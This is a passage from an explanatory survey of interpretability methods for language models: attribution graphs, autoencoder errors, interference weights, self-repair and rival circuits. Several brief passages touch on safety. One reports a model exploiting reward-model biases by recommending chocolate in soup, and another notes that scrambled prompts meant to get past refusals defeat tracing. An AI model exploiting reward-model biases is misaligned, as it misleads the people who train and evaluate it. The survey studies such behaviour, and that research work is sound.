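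The researchers found that the "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented which answer was correct. But the attention heads that normally carry that answer forward now often attended to the wrong option. This rules out the explanation that the heads select the right answer and a later layer reverses it.

One feature stood out in the queries of these heads. The researchers call it "refuse and redirect" because it is active in conversations where the model detects harm and offers the user an alternative. When they suppressed it, accuracy rose to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. This is good evidence that the feature acts by changing where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention would not show.

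The other half of the explanation has weaker support. The "refuse and redirect" feature has almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature. It interacts with features for harmful phrases, and lowers the attention score of text where they are active. On a typical head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. If this interaction is why the heads avoid the right answer, suppressing the main harm feature on that answer should also restore accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. Adding the feature to the wrong answer did raise accuracy, to 81%.

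The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm with many features across many layers, so suppressing one isn't enough. They also found that SAE errors interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they couldn't characterise. Anthropic presents the study as preliminary. The base model, which hadn't yet been trained as an assistant, still answered every question correctly when the harmful statement was present. Nobody has established whether later training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

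### Where tracing stops

Tracing stops at error nodes because they have no inputs, and in the worst case this hides the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled letters and irregular capitals, for a macro that searches for passwords, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the features related to refusal back to anything in the request.

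They don't find this surprising, because the text is unlike most of the CLT's training data. But people trying to get around a model's refusals often write unusual text on purpose, so graphs may be least informative on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

Whether larger dictionaries of features would help depends on what the errors contain. Most evidence comes from SAEs. If an SAE lacks a feature for some concept, the concept's contribution ends up in the error, and a linear function of the original activations should predict it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) fitted such functions for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They predicted about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

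The unpredictable remainder seems to differ in kind from the predictable part. New SAEs trained on it had higher error and less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the predictable part. It also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise. In the middle layers, it stayed about constant as SAEs grew with the number of active features held fixed. If that trend continues, adding features won't reduce the error below a certain level. Predicting the remainder from the SAE outputs of earlier layers reduced it more than a better search for active features did.

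Training SAEs on a single subject helps reduce the predictable part of their error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with general ones for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs had smaller errors, and a larger share of their remaining error was unpredictable. A researcher who cares about one subject could therefore get better coverage of it, but would still have to deal with the unpredictable error, which is the harder part.

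A preliminary study posted on the Alignment Forum, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, tested what the errors do in a grammar task where Gemma 2 2B has to continue phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a plural verb. Averaging out the residual-stream errors at the last word in all but the last two layers reduced the circuit score to 0.13. The researchers had guessed that the errors were partial steps towards a single "plural subject" feature in layer 18, but restoring that feature alone wasn't enough. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 brought the score back to between 0.75 and 0.85.

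Much of the errors' effect therefore passes through features that people can inspect, even though the errors themselves are unreadable. The experiment doesn't show what the errors contain. They might hold steps of a computation that the model spreads over several layers, ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or older mechanisms that training never removed.

These results are all about SAEs, and a transcoder's errors may differ because it has to imitate a computation. Better transcoders are reducing those errors only gradually. When Zhuo and colleagues let training determine how many active features each layer got, the replacement score was only 0.04 higher than when every layer got the same number.

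### Features that stay silent

An attribution graph contains only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to decline a question unless features for familiar names suppress them. Nothing suppresses them when the question is about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, so Haiku declines. When the question is about Michael Jordan, they are suppressed and Haiku answers, but the graph leaves them out because they are inactive.

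Attribution graphs omit inactive features, even when suppressing those features changed the model's response. Suppose the wording of a question adds 3 to the pre-activation of a "can't answer" feature, and the features for a familiar name subtract 5. The total is −2, so the feature is inactive, and the graph omits both the feature and the −5 edge that suppressed it. A reader sees the path from "Michael Jordan" to the answer, but not that the model would have declined to answer without this suppression. The same omission makes hallucinations hard to explain, since a model may invent an answer because something wrongly suppressed these features.

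Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts with known and unknown names, and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works well when there is an obvious comparison, but someone has to think of it first, and the main attraction of attribution graphs is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody had guessed. The CLT has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt. One proposal is to ablate active features and look for inactive ones that switch on. This would find features that a single active feature suppresses, but it could miss those that several suppress at once.

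### Features at the wrong level of detail

Features can also be too narrow. The graphs contain many "say X" features, but one labelled "say 'during'" may be active in only some of the contexts where the model produces that word. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that no feature was active on all twelve. The features became narrower as the CLT grew.

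Feature splitting divides a general concept among several narrow features. Each narrow feature may be meaningful, for example if it represents one kind of context in which "during" is likely, but a reader usually wants the general concept. In a related problem, feature absorption, specific features take over part of a general one. If New York and Los Angeles have their own features, a feature for cities in the United States may fail to activate on those two. A reader who saw that the general feature was inactive on "Los Angeles" might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't treated it as an American city.

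Splitting is one reason researchers group features into supernodes by hand. It also makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, because they may activate different features from the same group. A smaller CLT would have more general features but would leave more of the computation in error nodes. Changes that improve the replacement score can therefore make a graph's concepts less useful.

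Ameisen's team think the solution is a hierarchy in which general and specific features coexist. Matryoshka SAEs are one attempt at this. They nest small sets of features inside larger ones, and during training the small sets must reconstruct the activations on their own, which encourages them to stay general. Other researchers have proposed grouping related features after training.

### From one prompt to general mechanisms

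An attribution graph covers one prompt, so learning how a model handles a whole class of problems this way means drawing many graphs, which is slow. Virtual weights seem to offer a faster way. The part of a virtual weight that passes directly through the residual stream is the same on every prompt, so a table of these weights might show how the model's features connect in general.

This has worked for small domains. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on two-digit addition, most of the connections made sense. For instance, features for sums ending in 5 received input from features for adding 6 and 9 and from features for adding 7 and 8. Across all features, however, many of the largest weights connect unrelated concepts.

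Superposition can create virtual weights between unrelated features. Suppose a model stores three unrelated features in two dimensions, as vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees. A circuit that only copies each feature should have a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to the others. But the dot product of any two of the vectors is −0.5, so each feature has a virtual weight of −0.5 to the other two, as if it suppressed them. Researchers call these unwanted connections interference weights. They have no effect on the model if the features never occur together.

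In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting point and data sample. The useful weights were similar in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. In a more realistic version, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. The Anthropic team studied single prompts mainly to avoid interference.

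A partial remedy is to weight each connection by how often its two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × average(aₛ × aₜ) / average(aₜ)

V is the virtual weight, and aₛ and aₜ are the activities of the source and target. The adjusted weight is zero if the source and target are never active together. In the 18-layer model, this adjustment removed many odd connections from a "say a game name" feature. But it would also remove the link between a familiar name and the "can't answer" feature, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time as it.

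*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) studies interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The paper replaces the model's MLP layer with a transcoder and writes out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model counteract this weight, so it does little damage, but any effect it has makes the predictions worse.

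The researchers measured two properties of such weights. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises, on average, when they remove the weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here, a is the list of amounts the weight adds to each output's logit, and each output counts toward the variance in proportion to its predicted probability p. If a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.001, half the variance is about 0.002. If another weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3, half the variance is about 0.105, so the second weight is about 50 times as effective despite being half as large. By this measure, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN".

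Almost all of the most effective weights in the model were helpful. Weights in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful, so effectiveness can't fully separate the two. The loss was about 3.3 nats at the end of training. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised it by only about 0.01 nats, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by 0.07.

That still leaves about 50 million weights. Cutting the number to 1%, roughly the size of the original transformer, badly damaged the predictions. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, so better detection of interference wouldn't shrink the diagram much unless researchers also gave up some useful connections. The team estimates that the most helpful 2.4% of weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model. They suspect that the units are the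 problem, and that the same computation might need far fewer connections if it were written in terms of, for example, languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens.

It is unclear whether safety researchers can ignore interference weights. Olah and colleagues think alignment work probably can, since training doesn't favour these weights, but they aren't fully convinced. Interference may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A diagram that omits interference could miss the connections that such an attack exploits.

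## What happens when a model reaches an answer by several routes at once?

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answer by several routes in almost every prompt they studied. Some routes supply different parts of the answer, while others duplicate each other or compete. A graph simplified to a single chain leaves some of them out. Parallel routes also weaken the usual check on a graph, which is to remove a route and see whether the answer changes, because another route may still produce the same answer.

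### Addition and state capitals

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 59 feed a feature for adding such a pair, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another route handles last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. Neither route gives the answer alone. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, ten candidates remain, and only 95 ends in 5.

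Ameisen and colleagues checked that the routes are separate. Suppressing the rough-size features of the two numbers weakened the later features on that route without affecting the last-digit features, and suppressing the last-digit features did the reverse. When researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, a procedure that does not appear in the graph.

The routes overlap more when Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The main path runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital. But the graph also contains direct positive edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, bypassing "Texas". On this evidence, Haiku both worked out the answer and recalled an association.

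Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. This is evidence that the model uses the two-step route, but it doesn't show how much of the answer came from that route, because the "Dallas" features also feed the shortcut. The earlier experiment that replaced "Texas" with "California" is more informative. The shortcut should still have favoured Austin, but the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step route can outweigh the shortcut, at least when researchers intervene strongly on it.

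### Facts recalled by adding up evidence

Researchers had found parallel routes before attribution graphs existed. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the landmark. A few heads do both, and the MLP layers mostly promote countries in general. The model answers "Italy" because that word is promoted both as a country and as something associated with the Colosseum.

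Attention heads that read the subject often contribute irrelevant facts. One such head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This has little effect on the answer, because nothing else in the prompt supports "basketball".

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6, although no part of it tests for that directly. One part adds 1 to the logit of "true" if the number is divisible by 2, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. A constant bias of 1.5 favours "false". The model answers "true" for 12, because the total is 2, and "false" for 4 or 9, because the total is only 1.

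Their data set was small and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely tokens. But Ameisen and colleagues found a similar structure with attribution graphs. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path leads from the name to basketball and another from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had less effect on the other path.

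Additive recall also reveals a gap in many circuit studies. If researchers measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", any component that promotes names in general raises both logits, and its effect cancels out. Circuit scores usually rely on such a difference, so a circuit can score 1 and still omit the components that made the model produce a name at all.

### Either route, or both

An invented example shows why it matters how routes combine. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives an input of 10 from the route through Texas and 10 from the shortcut, and adds its activity to the logit of "Austin". The only other candidate, "Houston", has a logit of 2. Like the features in a CLT, "say Austin" is inactive if its total input is below a threshold. The table compares thresholds of 5 and 15.

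| Routes left intact | "Austin" logit, threshold 5 | Probability | "Austin" logit, threshold 15 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | over 99.9% | 20 | over 99.9% |
| Either one | 10 | over 99.9% | 0 | 12% |
| Neither | 0 | 12% | 0 | 12% |

If the threshold for producing the answer is low enough for either route to reach alone, a researcher who ablates them one at a time sees no change in the answer and wrongly concludes that neither matters. If the threshold is high enough that the model needs both routes, each ablation seems to show that the removed route was responsible for the whole answer.

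The attribution graph is the same in both cases. It has an edge of 10 from each route to "say Austin" and an edge of 20 from there to the output, so each route has half of the influence. The edges record how much input the feature received on this prompt, but not the threshold it had to reach. The researcher could look up the threshold in the transcoder and recalculate with one route removed, but that would only show what the substitute model does. The original model might combine the routes differently.

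*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a case where edge sizes are misleading. The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, including a bias towards chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The features for reward-model biases contributed to this answer only through a weak path, and features for ordinary recipes contributed more. But steering the bias features negatively changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak route can be decisive if the other routes are not quite enough without it, though negative steering is a stronger intervention than removing the features.

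*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats such cases as logic gates. In an OR gate either input is enough, in an AND gate both are necessary, and in an ADDER gate the contributions add up. The paper proves that the limits Heimersheim and Nanda showed with their two imaginary circuits hold for any circuit built from these gates. So if a circuit contains both OR and AND gates, neither corrupting a clean run nor restoring a corrupted one is enough alone to find every part of it.

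The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs only one input to each OR gate. Benchmarks that favour small circuits therefore encourage researchers to drop redundant routes. Two teams could drop different routes and publish different circuits for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a standard because a mechanism can matter even if the model would have reached the same answer without it.

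### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In the invented example, measuring the logit would have revealed the damage, because it fell from 20 to 10. In real models, other components often change their output after an ablation and hide much of the drop, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Wang and colleagues first noticed backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small while studying indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name. The researchers called them backup name movers.

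To measure the effect, we need to separate a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when we remove the component and let everything after it recompute. We might expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a component can also disrupt later steps.

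*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that for most layers and prompts, later layers partly compensated when one layer was disabled. The researchers ran a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they disabled an earlier attention layer. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit of the most likely token, reduced it less after the ablation. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

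It is unclear why models would have this ability, since nobody removes their layers in normal use. Wang's team suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that still work when a component fails.

Another conjecture, from Rushing and Nanda (2024) in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, is that many layers correct whatever errors remain in the answer the residual stream encodes so far. A later head would then perform a task only if no earlier head had. In support, they report that backup name movers began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But heads that perform basic tasks, such as induction heads, don't seem to have replacements.

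### Partial, noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text, ablating one attention head at a time in models of several sizes and families. They define it as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so removing a head raised the logit for the right token. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted the damage from removing them.

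Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation and needs no other head or neuron. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, the remaining 14.5 grows to about 14.8, so the logit falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

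Another part of the compensation comes from erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons can account for much of the erasure. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one particular head replaced at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible tended to vary between prompts, so researchers can't correct for them with one fixed list.

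Rushing and Nanda don't think this ruins the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they would still rank at the top despite partial repair. But the repair could put components near the cut-off on the wrong side of it.

An attribution graph's local replacement model freezes the normalisation divisors and attention patterns, so it can't reproduce repair that depends on changes in either. The graph may therefore overestimate how much an ablation damages the original model, even if it correctly describes the run without the ablation.

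### Opposition before the ablation

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. In their account, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed component in the intact model, and the ablation merely reduces that opposition.

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that stops opposing, because it compares only two states and both would appear to contribute more afterwards. Ahmad's team therefore changed the signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model they found one or two neurons, the "core", that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

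They then set the core's activity to a dose, λ. The core has its normal activity at λ = 1, its activity on the partner statement at λ = −1, and the midpoint of the two at λ = 0. At each dose they measured the contribution of later neurons and other small units to the right verdict. To do this, they replaced a unit's activity with its value on the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose there too, and recorded how far the verdict's margin fell.

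A backup that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the core's signal becomes weak, and then more. A unit that always responds in proportion to the core should instead follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core favours neither verdict, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. If γ is negative, Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B has an "own" value of −0.33 on true statements and a γ of −0.73. The line puts its contribution at −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 when the core has its value from the false statement. A researcher who saw only the first and last of these values would think that the neuron had compensated for the change in the core.

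Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. Curves predicted these results better, so the response is only approximately linear. But it is smooth, which fits constant opposition better than a switch.

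The evidence is weaker for the original backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 Small with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the line, all as counterweights. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that earlier work had shown suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. The steepest slope for a backup name mover was only −0.13, and two of the backups had no measurable slope. Without the intact model's data, two heads failed the test, and one head that the core could not influence passed it.

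The main experiment also covers a single task with a one-word answer. The researchers chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. The study makes a good case that much apparent self-repair is standing opposition, but it does not rule out that some components switch on to compensate.

### What an ablation measures

The two accounts imply different values for a component's contribution. In the erasure example, if the later component always subtracts 0.7x in response to the early one, the early component's net contribution is 0.3x, and the ablation measures it correctly. If the later component is instead a backup that adds 0.7x only after the early one is removed, the early component contributed the full x, and the ablation understates it.

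A counterweight can appear in a graph with a negative edge because it is active in the normal run, but a silent backup can't appear at all. Lindsey and colleagues often saw features in late layers that reduce the logit of the likely next token, such as "Austin" in the Dallas prompt. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure. Graphs would miss counterweights that act through attention. In GPT-2 Small, the strength of a later head's response to the name movers correlated with its query weights, which help determine where it attends, but not with its key or value weights.

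Ahmad and colleagues also point out that researchers who ablate a component usually don't know how large a dose they are giving. This point doesn't depend on their account of self-repair. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3, so each unit of λ changes the activity by 1. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −3, which goes far past the false statement's value and pushes the verdict towards "false" instead of just removing information. If the two activities were 3.2 and 2.8, the same ablation would be a dose of −15.

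Replacing the activity with its average is a milder intervention, but its size still varies across prompts. For one of the name movers in GPT-2 Small, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs. Averaging over prompts therefore mixes interventions of very different sizes, which may be one reason self-repair looks so noisy.

### Testing routes together

Ablating several components at once is the obvious way to handle redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. Even the 55-node graph mentioned earlier has 1,485 pairs.

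Researchers can narrow the search for backup routes if they already know the main one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the three main name movers from GPT-2 Small and measures how much more important each remaining head becomes. This method scored 0.94 at picking out eight backup heads documented in earlier work, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single ablation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A further backup could still stay hidden until the known backups are removed as well.

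Some behaviours have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that represent whether something is alive. In each of four models, the researchers removed the circuit they had found and repeated the search on what was left. The second search recovered almost none of the behaviour. This is good evidence against a second compact circuit, but the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

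Comparing direct and total effects takes less compute, and a large gap suggests that later components reacted. But the comparison is of little use for early layers, because they affect the answer mainly through later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation during the experiment, so that changes in the size of the residual stream aren't mistaken for repair.

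Path-specific tests address the Dallas problem most directly. A researcher would block only the signal that the "Texas" features receive from the "Dallas" features, leaving the shortcut intact, instead of suppressing the "Dallas" features everywhere. A second run would block only the shortcut, and a third would block both routes. Comparing these with the normal run would show whether either route is enough and whether the model needs both. The same design takes 1,024 runs for ten routes, and almost ten million if the researcher tests five strengths of intervention on each route.

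## Can two different circuits explain the same behaviour equally well?

If a model can reach an answer in several ways, several explanations may pass the same tests. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. Researchers who publish "the circuit" for a behaviour usually assume that it is identifiable.

One set of measurements can support two explanations. In an invented example, a unit in a small network receives two on-off inputs, a and b. Its activity is 0 when both are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The unit computes "a or b" if we count it as active above 0.2, and "a and b" if we count it as active above 0.8. Both descriptions fit every measurement, but they could lead to different accounts of the rest of the network.

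Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ambiguity in networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, then either found a circuit and worked out what it computed, or proposed an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Both strategies gave many perfect answers. Several circuits made no errors, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network under intervention. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the result as overwhelming non-identifiability and note that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

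### When any algorithm fits any network

The second strategy relies on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network's internal state, and changing a variable affects the answer in the same way as changing the corresponding part. The usual test is a form of activation patching called an interchange intervention.

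The proposed algorithm for the earlier Boolean network, which computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), has a variable for whether a and b differ. This variable should correspond to the neurons e and f. If the network's answer is true and we overwrite e and f with their values from a run in which a and b are equal, the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to false. It does, just as it did when we set e to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

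A language model is unlikely to store a variable in two easily identified neurons. Researchers therefore train a map that converts the model's internal state into the algorithm's variables, swap the variable's value, and convert the result back. Most use linear maps because they assume that models encode information linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) concludes that causal abstraction becomes vacuous without this restriction. In its experiments, nonlinear maps reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random parameters, which had learned no algorithm.

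This is possible because a flexible map can compute the algorithm itself. As long as the internal state still distinguishes the inputs, the map can recover a and b, compute the XOR, and produce a new state that makes the network give the required answer. A linear map is much less able to do this, but it may miss anything the model stores nonlinearly. Researchers who allow nonlinear maps therefore need a random network as a control.

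### Two circuits with 96 connections in common

Toy networks might be unusually ambiguous, since a Boolean function of two inputs has only four cases to test. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for more than one circuit in GPT-2 Small that performs indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John. They trained an on-off switch for each of the model's roughly 32,500 connections until a small set was enough for the task. Then they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

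The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined connections. When all connections outside a circuit were set to zero, each circuit still scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. Pairs of circuits for eight other grammar and coding benchmarks overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit in those pairs had an accuracy above 91%.

Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. By a rough calculation, though, two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, about half the 96 found. The low figure also depends on the penalty, since two ordinary searches from different random starting points gave circuits that overlapped by 18.5%.

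The researchers then ran 20 searches and found that the number of connections shared by every circuit kept falling. They take this as evidence against a common core. But all 20 circuits shared 20 connections without the penalty and 11 with it, whereas 20 random sets of connections of the same size as the circuits would almost certainly share none. Those 11 connections alone were enough for over 90% accuracy, and three of them were enough for 86.7%.

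Those three connections form a single path from the input through the first MLP layer to one late attention head and on to the output. The circuit keeps the information the head moves but removes the inputs that determine where it attends, so the head attends in the same way regardless of the text. Wang and colleagues found in their original study of this task that this head lowers the scores of names in the text. The tiny circuit may therefore score "Mary" higher only because "John" appears twice and has its score lowered more. The accuracy test would not detect such a shortcut because it checks only which of the two names scores higher.

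### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove that rival circuits can exist. The proof assumes that each connection adds a separate amount to the model's output scores, and that the right answer leads by a safe margin. It also assumes that two sets of connections share few members but add up to nearly the same total, and that circuits made from them stay close to the full model. Under these assumptions, both circuits give the same answers as the full model.

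The proof assumes most of what it concludes. The researchers use a counting argument to show that two such sets should exist, because there are so many possible sets that some must have nearly equal totals. The proof counts one connection for each attention head and MLP layer, or 156 in GPT-2 Small, and these can form at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ sets of any one size. If each prompt had ten distinguishable outcomes, 46 prompts would have 10⁴⁶ combinations of outcomes. That is more than the number of sets, so the argument would no longer guarantee a match. The finer connections used in the experiments would allow more prompts, but still a limited number.

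Equal totals also show only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could be wrong. The proof rules this out by assuming that every pruned circuit stays close to the full model, which is untrue of a circuit with no connections. The assumption that contributions can be added together is reasonable for small changes, but these circuits leave out about 96% of the model's connections. The case for rival circuits in language models therefore depends on the experiments.

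### Different connections, same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different connections also compute different things. Their main task was copying, in which the model has to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

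The circuits found for rare and common words differed, but most of the variation came from repeating the search. Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 37% to 76%, depending on the model, while circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39% to 80%.

The more informative test was to exchange parts between circuits. The researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, the universal core, and added those found for only one band. These extra connections raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly on their own band. In all but the smallest model, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions made up nearly all the difference between the core and the full circuits. The core also contained most of the induction heads, which do the copying.

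A test that finds no difference may be insensitive, so the researchers built a case with a known difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt: copy from the prompt, or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, circuits for different rules overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

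Another of their tests is less convincing. They swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, and in the larger models the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time. But that result is from the layer where swapping worked best, usually near the end of the network. At that depth the stream probably contains the answer, however the model found it.

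Describing circuits more coarsely can also hide gaps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. Under this rule, the universal core had an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99, depending on the model. When the researchers kept only the selected connections, accuracy fell to between 0.12 and 0.62.

### One circuit, two mechanisms

The reverse mistake is to assume that a single circuit implements a single mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. One task was addition and the other was entity binding, in which the model reads, for example, that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then has to say what box D contains.

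The addition circuit had a circuit score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, where the circuit found on entity binding alone scored slightly lower, at 0.60. Nearly all of the mixture circuit's connections were also in the separate circuits, with 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. A high circuit score therefore doesn't show that all the prompts share a mechanism.

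Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of related variants, testing whether each variant's circuit explained the other variant about as well as the other's own circuit did.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
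|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 pairs transferred in both directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list scored 0.93 on the first item but 0.27 on the eighth. But entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe one task. Transfer in one direction is also ambiguous because one mechanism might contain the other, or the two might partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

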